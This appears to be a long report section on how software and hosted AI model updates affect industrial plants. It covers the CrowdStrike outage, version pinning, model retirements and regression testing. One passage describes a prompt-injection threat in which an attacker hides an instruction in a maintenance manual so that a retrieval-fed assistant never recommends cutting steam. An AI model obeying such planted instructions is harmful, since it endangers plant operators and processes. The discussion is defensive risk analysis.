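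The antivirus program had an engine and a set of signatures, which were patterns of known malware that the engine looked for in files. The engine contained a hidden flaw that certain signatures could activate. The flaw caused a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for something the other holds, so neither can continue. The utility had not found the flaw in testing because its test servers read and wrote far fewer files than the live ones. On the live servers, the energy management software, a backup service and the antivirus program all worked on files at once, which gave the deadlock many more chances to occur.

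During the outages, the utility could not control equipment at the affected substations or run automatic generation control. Staff at regional centres still had separate monitoring systems and reported abnormal conditions by other means. The reliability coordinator for the wider region sent the utility its area control error every ten minutes, and the utility's operators dispatched the power stations manually. These arrangements kept the grid under supervision, but control was much slower.

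The frozen servers did not trigger the automatic switch to standby machines. Their readings for processor, memory, network and disk use stayed within limits, so anyone relying on them would have thought the servers were healthy.

The antivirus vendor first blamed a faulty signature. The utility installed a new one and restarted the services it had switched off as a precaution. Five days later, the servers froze again. This time the engineers isolated an affected server for analysis and reproduced the deadlock by running the three kinds of software together. The vendor then confirmed that the engine itself was at fault. NERC advises testing a vendor's explanation rigorously before accepting it.

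That advice is hard to follow with a hosted model. The utility had the failed server and could copy it for experiments. A plant has no copy of a provider's model, so its engineers would depend on the provider to find the cause, and Anthropic took weeks to explain the faults in its own Claude Code.

The difference between test and live servers matters for language models too. Cooper and colleagues found that the way serving software groups requests can change a model's output. An automation supplier that tests an assistant when the service is quiet may therefore miss some answers that plants will get when it is busy.

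### A file that the version setting did not cover

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. Sensor releases are new versions of the program itself, and customers can install the latest one or stay one or two versions behind. Content files contain rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, and CrowdStrike sends them out between releases to respond to new threats quickly. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that customers could choose the version only for sensor releases.

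At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty content file that crashed Windows computers running version 7.11 or later of its sensor if they were online to receive it. Version 7.11 had been available since 28 February, so customers who stayed one version behind would still have received the file unless their version predated 7.11. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. *The July 19th Global IT Outages*, a Congressional Research Service note, cites Microsoft's estimate that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

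CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, new in version 7.11, that had 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch was harmless as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program did not need to look up a value. On 19 July, a new rule put a specific pattern in that field. The program looked for a 21st value, read beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows.

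CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule several times. But its 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test on 5 March used a rule that matched any value. Four rules went out to customers in March and April and worked normally. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new rules before their release in July, but it was written on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. More tests of the same kind would also have missed the fault, because they used only a wildcard in the 21st field.

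CrowdStrike later added the missing checks and began releasing content in stages, pausing after each to look for problems. If it had stopped the faulty update after a first stage covering 1 percent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. Customers can now also choose when and where to install content files and subscribe to their release notes.

An update to CrowdStrike's rules crashed computers, even though the rules are, as the company correctly says, configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". A hosted model's system prompt is also configuration, but it helps determine the answers a reactor operator gets from the assistant.

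### How far the CrowdStrike failure reached plants

The best first-hand evidence from industrial sites comes from GE Vernova, which supplies and monitors power-station equipment. According to its *Holding Statement* (2024), its monitoring and diagnostics business used CrowdStrike's software for some services at remote sites, including on devices installed there to monitor equipment. Most of the business's systems were only slightly disrupted. On 22 July, three days after the faulty release, some of the devices were still out of service, and GE Vernova expected that site staff might have to help restore them. The outage affected monitoring, and the company reported no loss of control.

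*Tesla halted some production lines due to global IT outage* (Jin and Sriram, 2024) cites a Business Insider report that Tesla had halted some lines in Texas and Nevada, and an internal Tesla email, seen by Reuters, that lists "manufacturing devices" among the machines with blue screens. A car on a stopped line can usually wait for the line to restart, but chemicals in a hot tank keep reacting, so this case is a poor guide to what a similar crash would do in a process plant.

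The grid was largely unaffected. On the day of the outage, Public Power Current collected statements from six regional US grid operators. All six reported normal or reliable operation, though ISO New England had to restore some internal systems. Stahl's *Understanding CrowdStrike & Other Security Threats to the Energy Industry*, a presentation from the utility Avangrid, lists disruption to customer support but none to energy delivery. The slides date the outage four days too early, so they add little to the operators' statements.

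Tom Alrich, a consultant on grid security, had not heard of any electric utility having trouble with its operational technology after the CrowdStrike update. In Energy Central's *Did NERC CIP compliance protect utilities from the CrowdStrike update?*, he attributes this to utilities' refusal to allow automatic updates. The grid's security standards require a process for testing new signatures on the more important control systems, but Alrich doubts that any utility had time to run such a test before the news broke. If he is right, the delay before installation protected the utilities, not the test. This is one consultant's impression, but the explanation is reasonable.

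Weiss, the consultant who had commented on Hatch, writes in Control Global's *CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Stuxnet demonstrated the cyber fragility of IT and OT* that the failure also affected operator screens, data historians and engineering workstations with CrowdStrike's software. This is likely, since these systems often run on Windows. But Weiss names no plant and describes no consequence for a process, so the article doesn't show how serious the effects were.

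Weiss also argues that plants should have waited several days before installing the update. At the time, CrowdStrike gave customers no setting to delay it. To wait, a plant would have had to disconnect its computers from CrowdStrike's servers or not use the product, and either would have weakened its defence against attackers.

The faulty file interrupted monitoring at some industrial sites and probably stopped some car production, but these accounts don't document a process plant that lost control of its process.

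### How a hosted-model update compares

The incidents differ from a hosted-model update in who makes the change, who knows about it and how easily people can notice and undo it.

| Change | Who makes it | Who knows the date | How people undo it | How the failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch, 2008 | An engineer from Southern Company | Southern Company | Engineers removed the network connections | Automatic shutdown |
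| Generation control, 2019 | The utility's own staff | Support staff and the dispatcher | Programmers disabled the alarm, then shortened its text | The control task stopped |
| Antivirus software, 2022 report | The vendor wrote the signatures and the utility installed them | The vendor and the utility | Engineers disabled services, then removed the flawed engine | Servers froze while their performance readings looked normal |
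| CrowdStrike, 2024 | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike withdrew the file; some devices needed help on site | Windows crashed |
| Silent update of a hosted model | The model provider or automation supplier | Possibly nobody at the plant | The provider or supplier restores the old version, if it still has it | Possibly just different advice |

Knowing when the software changed makes the cause of a fault easier to find. In December 2019, the utility's support staff had installed the new software themselves, so they had good reason to suspect it. They found the faulty message and fixed it the same day. If the example reactor started to oscillate after a silent update, its engineers would probably check the thermometer, the steam valve and the raw material first, because those are known to go wrong and nobody would have told them that the model had changed.

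An update to a hosted model may be easier to reverse than an update to software installed on site. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file within 78 minutes, but that didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online. The provider of a hosted model can restore an old version without sending anyone to a plant. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025. However, the plant can't start the rollback itself. The engineers at Hatch could unplug a cable. A plant owner can switch off a hosted assistant, but can't get the old version back unless the provider agrees that something is wrong.

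In both cases, restoring the old software does not correct product that the update has already affected. If the reactor has run too cool overnight, the batch will still contain too much unreacted material after the old model is restored in the morning.

The most important difference is how the failure appears. Three of the four incidents in the table began when a reactor, a control task or Windows stopped. The frozen antivirus servers were less obvious because their performance readings looked healthy, but operators soon noticed that their screens and controls no longer worked. Obvious failures are disruptive, but they also prompt people to use their fallback. In 2019, for example, the dispatcher was giving power stations new instructions soon after the second failure.

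*NERC Lessons Learned*, a summary for the grid operator PJM (Hatch, 2023), describes a case closer to what a hosted model might do. A grid company made a scheduled quarterly update to its model of the grid, which was not an AI model. An error in translating the model caused automatic generation control to send invalid setpoints to power stations, and the software kept issuing them without crashing.

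The grid company was already calculating the area control error continuously, so staff had a reason to investigate when the error left its expected range. A plant that uses an AI assistant may have no such measure for the assistant's advice. In the example reactor, the unreacted share serves as one, but it reveals the problem only after the advice has affected the product.

The reactor in the previous section also shows how slowly a failure can develop. With the updated model, the swings in the unreacted share grew by about 5 percent an hour. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to find and withdraw its file. In that time the swings would have grown by about 6 percent, which no one would notice on a screen. A provider with an excellent record of reversing updates quickly could therefore still leave a plant with bad advice for days, because nobody would have asked for a reversal.

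### Faults that wait for a trigger

An update can contain a fault for a long time before it causes a failure. The alarm message in 2019 required a change of more than 200 megawatts, which came 75 minutes after the switch. CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed for 142 days, from the release of version 7.11 to the first rule that used the 21st field. In a case like this, an engineer who looks only at what changed on the day of the failure could miss the earlier update that contributed to it, since the July rule was harmful only in combination with the February release.

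Releasing an update in stages helps if the trigger is common. Some 8.5 million computers crashed soon after receiving CrowdStrike's file, so a small first group would have revealed the fault almost at once. It helps much less if the trigger is rare. If triggers occur at random, at an average rate r per plant, the probability that a trial on N plants for a time t meets none of them is:

P = e^(−r × N × t)

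Suppose an update makes an assistant give bad advice only during the dangerous kind of upset that the example reactor has once every ten years. The automation supplier tries the update at ten similar plants for a month before releasing it to the rest. Then r is 0.1 a year, N is 10 and t is one-twelfth of a year, so the expected number of upsets is 0.083 and P is about 92 percent. The trial would very probably end without such an upset, and the supplier would correctly report that ten plants had used the new version for a month without trouble. To bring P down to 5 percent, the trial would have to last three years.

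Waiting for process upsets is therefore a poor way to learn how a new version handles them. The supplier has to create those conditions deliberately, as CrowdStrike now does by testing every field with a non-wildcard value.

### Why the comparison has limits

In 2019, programmers could identify a single faulty message, and they wrote a script that calculated the maximum length of every other alarm message to see whether any exceeded the limit. Once CrowdStrike knew what to look for, it could likewise check that no other type of rule had a mismatch between fields and values. But if a new version of a language model underestimates how fast a tank heats, the error does not lie in any single one of its billions of weights, and no script can list the other situations in which the model will make the same mistake. Engineers can find them only by trying more cases.

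In another respect, hosted models are less dangerous than the incidents suggest. CrowdStrike's software ran on the same computers as its customers' work, so its crash stopped that work. A hosted assistant that only advises can fail completely without affecting the controllers. The reactor would keep its last setpoint, and the operator would work without suggestions. For a well-separated assistant, an outage is mostly an inconvenience, and the more serious risk is an update that leaves it running but makes its advice wrong.

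Public records also probably underrepresent gradual failures compared with sudden ones, though by how much is unknown. A nuclear plant has to notify the regulator of an unplanned shutdown, and a utility is unlikely to miss losing its control system for 81 minutes, but nobody has to report that a plant used 2 percent more steam for a month after an update.

Weiss told Krebs that plants outside the nuclear industry had probably had events like the one at Hatch but had not made them public. His guess is reasonable, but an unnamed event with no date, mechanism or measured effect is weak evidence, because nobody can check whether an update caused it. Anonymous reports can still be useful if they give enough detail. NERC withholds the names of utilities but gives the length of the alarm message, the order of events and the conditions that reproduced the deadlock, so other engineers can judge whether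 the explanation makes sense.

An incident caused by an update to a hosted model could also be recorded under another cause. Suppose the old version would have recommended cutting the steam, but the new one recommends holding the temperature. The operator follows the recommendation, the reactor overheats, and the safety system shuts it down. Every instrument and valve has worked correctly, so an investigator may well conclude that the operator made a poor decision. To trace the incident to the update, the investigator would have to replay the logged input through both versions.

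## Version pinning: what it holds fixed and for how long

With version pinning, the software that calls a model names one snapshot instead of an alias, so a new release changes nothing until someone edits that name. Pinning also makes it more likely that the old version still exists and that someone has recorded its identifier. An investigator needs both to replay a logged input through the old and new versions. The automation supplier usually writes the calling software, so a plant owner has to ask whether the product uses a pin.

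Several large providers say they keep a pinned model's weights fixed, but they change the software that serves those weights and retire most snapshots within about two years. An owner who tested an assistant on thirty past alarms could rely on the results for years only if the weights and serving software both stayed the same and the provider kept the snapshot running for as long as the plant needed it.

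### Snapshots, aliases and upgrade settings

A model's name does not reliably show whether it pins a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot whose weights and configuration the company does not update, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic changed its convention between the two, and calls it a "common misconception" that the newer undated names follow the latest release. Google's names can mislead in the same way. Google Cloud used gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, but Google now gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example of a stable model. Google also promises less than Anthropic, saying only that stable models "usually don't change".

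Some aliases are designed to move to new models. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded a new model behind the name chat-latest and said that the company would keep updating it. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead.

ABB's Genix Copilot uses Azure, where the customer ties each deployment to a model version and chooses one of three upgrade settings. Microsoft describes these settings as follows.

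| Setting | When a new default version comes out | When Microsoft retires the current version |
|---|---|---|
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | Switches to the new version | Switches to the current default |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | Stays on the old version | Switches to the next available version |
| NoAutoUpgrade | Stays on the old version | Stops working |

Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default version. The settings apply to standard deployments, but customers who reserve capacity have to move to a new version themselves.

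The OnceCurrentVersionExpired setting pins a deployment to its current model version until that version retires, then changes the model. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and automatically moved deployments on its Standard service to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available on that service until then, so customers could test it only on another type of deployment.

NoAutoUpgrade is the better setting for an assistant that advises the operators of the example reactor, because an outage is less dangerous than an unnoticed change of model. However, someone has to track the retirement date. Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from many providers, does not automatically move users to another model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, requests to a model fail after its end date.

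### Eleven models under one name

DeepSeek's API shows how the model behind a name can change without a pin. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under the name deepseek-chat, all recorded in DeepSeek's *Change Log*, from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. The releases came about two months apart on average, but two in September 2025 were only seven days apart. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and set 24 July as the date the name would stop working.

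Its successor, deepseek-v4-flash, has a version number in its name but was no more stable. In April the name referred to a preview. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the preview with a model of the same size and architecture that had a new round of post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers. On 10 September it retired that model too and sent requests for the name to V4.1 Flash. A customer who never changed the name would have used three models in less than five months.

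Anyone who repeated Rosenthal's distillation experiment in October through DeepSeek's own API, with the name deepseek-v4-flash, would have tested a different model.

None of these changes was silent, and many were improvements. The May 2024 release, for example, raised the share of replies that software could parse as JSON, a common machine-readable format, from 78 to 85 percent in DeepSeek's tests. But customers who used the name could not refuse a change or postpone it until they had tested it.

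### The software around the weights

Even with a true snapshot, the serving software can change. Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each token can all change under a fixed identifier, and that this occasionally causes "minor differences in observable behavior". It tells customers who notice unexpected differences on a stable identifier that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. "Minor" may be right for routine updates, but it does not describe Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025, which corrupted some answers although nobody had changed the weights.

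Microsoft promises more, saying that the weights and interfaces of a generally available model are fixed and that security patches to the software running it "don't affect outputs". Outsiders cannot easily check this. For example, nobody has established whether the suspected changes on Azure in 2025 came from new model versions or from the software running them.

A model's name also doesn't specify how precisely the host stores its weights. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at about four bits per weight, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Together AI was the only one of seven hosts to publish this information. A supplier that moved an assistant to another host could therefore change the assistant's answers without changing the model's name.

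The interface can change as well. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the API version of 21 October 2026 removed the temperature setting, so a request that includes it returns an error. Under earlier API versions, models from Claude 4.7 onwards already reject any temperature other than the default. An assistant that relied on a low temperature to make its answers more repeatable would need a different method before moving to one of these models.

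OpenAI closed its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November and told customers to move them into their own code. This caused extra work but probably makes pinning easier, because a supplier can then keep the system prompt under the same version control as the rest of its software. To support a plant's test records, a pin should include the host, the API version, the system prompt, the documents available for retrieval and, where the host discloses it, the precision of the weights, as well as the model's identifier.

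### What an outsider can verify

A customer who pins a snapshot relies on the provider to run it. Abraham and Bucknall checked how far anyone else could confirm that the provider does so, using the public documentation and ordinary API access of nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
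| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Nine providers let customers see a version number, but four of them give no documented assurance that it identifies a fixed snapshot.

GPT-5 illustrates the problem with verification. OpenAI published forty pages of safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but did not say which of the API's dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard by stating that it had evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. Customers must also trust the provider to report the correct model identifier in an API response.

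The scorecard also covers seven hosts, including Azure and Bedrock. Six met three of the four criteria for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. Replicate has the strongest form of pinning in the sample. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files, so changing a single bit produces a different code. Old versions stay available under their own hashes. If DeepSeek had identified its models this way, each of the ten releases would have had a different identifier, and a customer could have stayed on any of them while the host kept it running. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash, but an honest mistake would be much easier to discover.

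One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the providers, so it is unknown how often a second rater would have disagreed. The count of five could plausibly shift by one or two. The count of zero is more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples. Both counts measure only what companies disclose, and a provider could keep its snapshots stable without documenting it.

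A related audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached the same conclusion for seven developers and six hosts. In its small experiments, including one that repeated fixed requests over 30 days, deployed models' answers varied with time, language and the service that ran them, but the public documentation was not good enough to determine why.

For a plant, the missing link to the provider's safety evaluation is less serious than it sounds, because that evaluation would not cover steam valves. The owner needs to know whether the assistant is still the one that passed the plant's own tests, and can get evidence of this by replaying recorded cases. However, the contract may not allow such testing. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. They are unlikely to object to a plant's acceptance tests,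 but a supplier would be wise to get written permission.

### Eighteen months in a twenty-year plant

Providers retire old models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Their notice periods vary widely, and DigitalOcean, a smaller host, gives only 14 days.

| Service | Stated notice before retirement | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; possibly only 2 weeks for previews | Set model by model |
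| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Set model by model |
| Microsoft Azure | Date fixed at launch; a reminder at least 60 days before | Normally 18 months |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days | Minimum date usually on the model's card |

Providers sometimes give customers no more than the stated minimum notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice for all five retirements it announced in 2026, although it had given six months in early 2025. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half of what its policy promises for generally available models, and OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. It will also shut down GPT-4.1-mini that day, the model that dealt with the stuck cooling valve in every run of Vyas and colleagues' experiment. A plant that relied on GPT-4.1-mini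 would have three months to find out whether the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, can do the same.

Anthropic has retired eleven snapshots with a date in their identifiers, and they lasted between 12 and 25 months from that date, with a median of 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 will have lasted 16 months when it shuts down on 11 December, and its GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 will last 29 months.

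How long a pinned version stays available depends as much on the host as on the provider. Microsoft retired that same GPT-4o snapshot from its Standard service nine and a half months before OpenAI's date. Amazon scheduled Claude 3 Haiku to stay on Bedrock for 143 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it from its own API. Google Cloud used to retire stable Gemini models a year after release, but more recently it listed gemini-3.5-flash with no retirement date announced, so customers have no date to plan around.

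A plant also gets less than the full lifetime. If a snapshot lasts L months, the supplier adopts it a months after its release and testing takes v months, the time in service is:

U = L − a − v

Suppose a supplier adopts a model on Azure four months after its launch and tests it for three. That leaves 11 of the 18 months. A plant that keeps its control system for twenty years would then need about 22 models. With Anthropic's median lifetime of 14 months, each model would serve for only 7 months and the plant would need about 34. Testing also has to fit into a narrow window, because Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before it retires the old model.

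A model can become unavailable to some customers before its retirement date. On Azure, a subscription that has never used a model can't start using it once the model is 12 months old. A company that builds a second reactor a year after the first and uses a new subscription for it might be unable to give it the assistant that the first one uses. On Bedrock, existing customers may lose access to a model during its notice period if they don't use it for 15 days. A plant with its own account could lose its tested assistant during a month-long maintenance shutdown.

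Customers can sometimes keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity, and Amazon allows private arrangements with the model's provider, but Microsoft grants no extensions. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but has set no date.

### A withdrawal by government order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic can't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut both models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates their return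 to 1 July, 19 days later.

Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company objected that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people used. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raises the disputed question of whether export law covers the mere use of a model. This uncertainty makes it hard for a plant owner to estimate the chance of another such order.

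Pinning could not help because Anthropic had stopped serving the snapshot. Anthropic now commits in its schedule not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, but that commitment doesn't bind a government. OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to retire a model faster for safety, security or compliance reasons.

Both models were new in June, so few control products are likely to have depended on them. If a plant used one that did, and the supplier's software displayed an error, operators would have worked without the assistant for 19 days. If the software automatically called another model, they would have received advice from a model that perhaps nobody had tested on their process. Microsoft recommends keeping a tested fallback for every production application. The fallback would have to come from a different provider or run inside the plant to remain available under an order like this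 one.

### Open weights on site

The strongest form of pinning is to download a model with published weights and run it on the plant's own server. According to Tech Policy Press, nobody can practically contain weights once they are public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep theirs on servers in the United States and sell access. A later order or retirement notice would not remove the plant's copy. For example, Microsoft has retired Meta's Llama 3 70B from Azure in favour of Llama 3.3, but a plant that had saved the older model's files could still run it. Emerson's Ovation Virtual Advisor already uses Llama 3 on a dedicated server.

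On site, the plant owner can also keep the serving software, system prompt and weight precision fixed. An engineer can hash the weights at commissioning and check the hash whenever the server restarts. The server can handle requests one at a time, which avoids the variation that Cooper and colleagues found when serving software grouped requests differently. If the assistant's advice then changes in a replay, the engineer has only a few possible causes to check, all of them inside the plant.

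The first expense is a server with enough memory to hold the model. A model such as gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights, which take up 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each or 60 gigabytes at four bits, not counting working memory. The four-bit version can run on a much cheaper server, but the owner has to test the model at the precision the plant will use. The owner also needs a spare server and people who can maintain both servers.

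Hardware limits how long the pin lasts. Servers wear out in well under twenty years, and their replacements will have different chips, on which the same weights can produce different text. Buying identical spares at the start postpones this problem.

The plant may also give up capability, depending on the task. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash prevented shutdowns as reliably as Claude Sonnet 5 but made unnecessary interventions more often. A model kept for ten years will also fall further behind newer ones every year.

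Freezing a model preserves its mistakes along with its useful behaviour. A supplier can work around a known error with a rule or a line in the system prompt, but any such change requires new tests.

### The security case for upgrading

Microsoft argues that customers cannot pin a version and forget about it, and should treat a new model like an upgrade to a database or a security library. OpenAI and Anthropic say they retire old models as safer ones become available. This matters in a plant because an attacker might hide an instruction in a maintenance manual, such as never to recommend cutting the steam, and wait for the retrieval software to pass it to the model. A newer model may be better at ignoring such instructions. If the plant runs published weights, the attacker can test the attack on an identical copy until it works, and a pinned model will remain vulnerable for years.

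Unlike a patch to a security library, which is normally meant to close one hole and leave everything else alone, a new snapshot can change any of the assistant's answers. An owner who upgrades to remove one weakness therefore has to repeat all the tests and may find new weaknesses. Delaying an upgrade also has some value, since waiting a few hours would have spared customers CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024. While the owner waits, limits on setpoints still apply to advice that an attacker has manipulated.

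Whether to keep a pinned version or upgrade depends mostly on what the assistant reads and what it can change. If it sees only the plant's own instruments on an isolated network, an attacker has few ways to reach it, and an old, well-tested version is probably safer. If it reads emails, web pages or documents from outside, the case for upgrading is much stronger.

The weights and the serving software can also follow different schedules. An owner who runs a model on site can patch the serving software promptly, after a replay to check that the answers haven't changed, and keep the weights until a known flaw justifies replacing them. With a hosted model, the provider decides when to patch the serving software and sets the retirement date that limits how long the owner can use the same weights.

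## Regression testing before a new model is adopted

When a pinned version is retired, somebody has to decide whether its successor is good enough for the plant. Regression testing provides evidence for this decision. Engineers run both versions on the same cases and look for answers that have become worse. Software teams have done this for decades, but Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argued in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that hosted language models require a different approach. A conventional test checks for the same output every time, whereas a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and its answers can change with small edits to the prompt or from one run to the next.

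For the example reactor, engineers would collect past situations and agree on the right answer for each, run both versions on each one repeatedly, and compare the results case by case. They would then try the new version on a simulated reactor, run it alongside the old one without acting on its output, and release it in stages. The automation supplier can do some of this for all its customers, but only the plant owner has the records of this reactor.

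### Collecting cases and agreeing on answers

Each test case reproduces a past moment at the plant, with the preceding hour of readings, the active alarms, the operator's question and any documents the retrieval software added. Alarm logs and incident reports are good sources of cases. Process engineers should write down the acceptable answers before they see what either model recommends, because a fluent answer could sway them. For an alarm at 84 °C, they might accept any setpoint from 76 to 78 °C or advice to call an engineer, and reject any advice to hold or raise the temperature. The operator's response at the time is useful information but may have been wrong.

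The test set should include cases the old version got wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of small open-weight models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. It excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 187 remaining questions that Llama 3 usually got right, 105 became reliably worse with Llama 3.1 and none became better. Of the 454 it usually got wrong, 163 improved and none became worse. This is partly arithmetic, since a score near 100 percent has little room to rise. A plant that tests only the cases its old assistant got right will therefore miss the improvements an update brings.

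Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set with different conditions. The permanent set lets engineers compare versions over the years. However, a supplier may adjust the system prompt until the assistant passes those cases, and passing them is then weaker evidence of how it will handle new situations. For the reactor, the fresh set could contain last month's alarms and recordings made with a new raw material.

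No test set covers everything that can happen in a plant. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts mutation testing, a software technique for checking whether tests catch faults. An engineer deliberately damages the assistant, for example by swapping two sensor labels or deleting a safety instruction from its prompt, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, the set has a gap. The method can reveal only gaps related to the kinds of damage someone thought to try.

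### Running each case more than once

Suppose the old version answers a certain alarm correctly 96 percent of the time and the new one 76 percent. If an engineer runs each version once, both will be right 73 percent of the time, and the engineer will see no change. If the engineer runs each 50 times, the old version should get about 48 right and the new one about 38, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in 100 tests.

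Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much testers miss when they run each question only once. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public test questions, 50 times per question and model, and compared the three possible upgrades. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. By this standard, performance on a question worsened in 202 cases. When they compared one randomly chosen run per model, only 87 of these cases appeared as a change from right to wrong, while 105 showed no change and 10 looked like improvements.

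Single runs miss reliable changes and raise false alarms. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, they missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were within normal variation.

The number of runs can depend on how serious the case is. Of the 200 recorded alarms from the reactor, 10 are dangerous. Running each dangerous alarm 50 times and each routine one five times takes 1,450 runs per version. Engineers should record the old version's answers before it is retired, because they cannot run a hosted model after that.

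### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the new version corrects 32 of its mistakes but makes 30 new ones. Accuracy rises slightly, from 90.0 to 90.2 percent, but the assistant is now wrong in 30 known situations where operators may trust it because it used to be right. The severity of those errors matters more than their number. A single answer that tells the operator to keep heating an overheating tank is a reason to reject the update, while 30 badly worded answers about maintenance schedules are a nuisance.

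Xu and Wu's results show that such flips are common even between recent commercial models:

| Upgrade | Test and number of questions | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge, 500 | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics, 100 | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions, 300 | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
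| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge, 500 | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics, 100 | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions, 300 | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

A customer who looked only at the average would have accepted the move to GPT-5.5 on all three tests. The drop in following instructions with GPT-5.6 Sol was almost entirely due to format, and shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scoring tolerated small differences in layout. Those differences still matter if software has to extract a setpoint from the answers.

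These rates are probably higher than a plant would find on routine questions. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because a test that every model always passes cannot reveal a difference between them.

Smaller models have shown a much wider range of flip rates. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They calculated flips as a share of the old version's correct answers. The lowest rate was 2.6 percent, or 31 of 1,196 school mathematics problems, when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5. The highest was 55.2 percent, or 248 of 449 harder problems, when version 0.3 of a Mistral model replaced version 0.2, even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Sheng and Lu ran each question once with randomness turned off, so some of these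 flips may be near-ties that went the other way. The models are also much weaker than the leading ones of 2026.

The losses can be concentrated in one subject. In Cacioli's study, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, doing reliably better on 11.0 percent of questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, the most relevant of the four subjects to a reactor. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points but did worse on 12.7 percent of questions, although chance could have produced that many.

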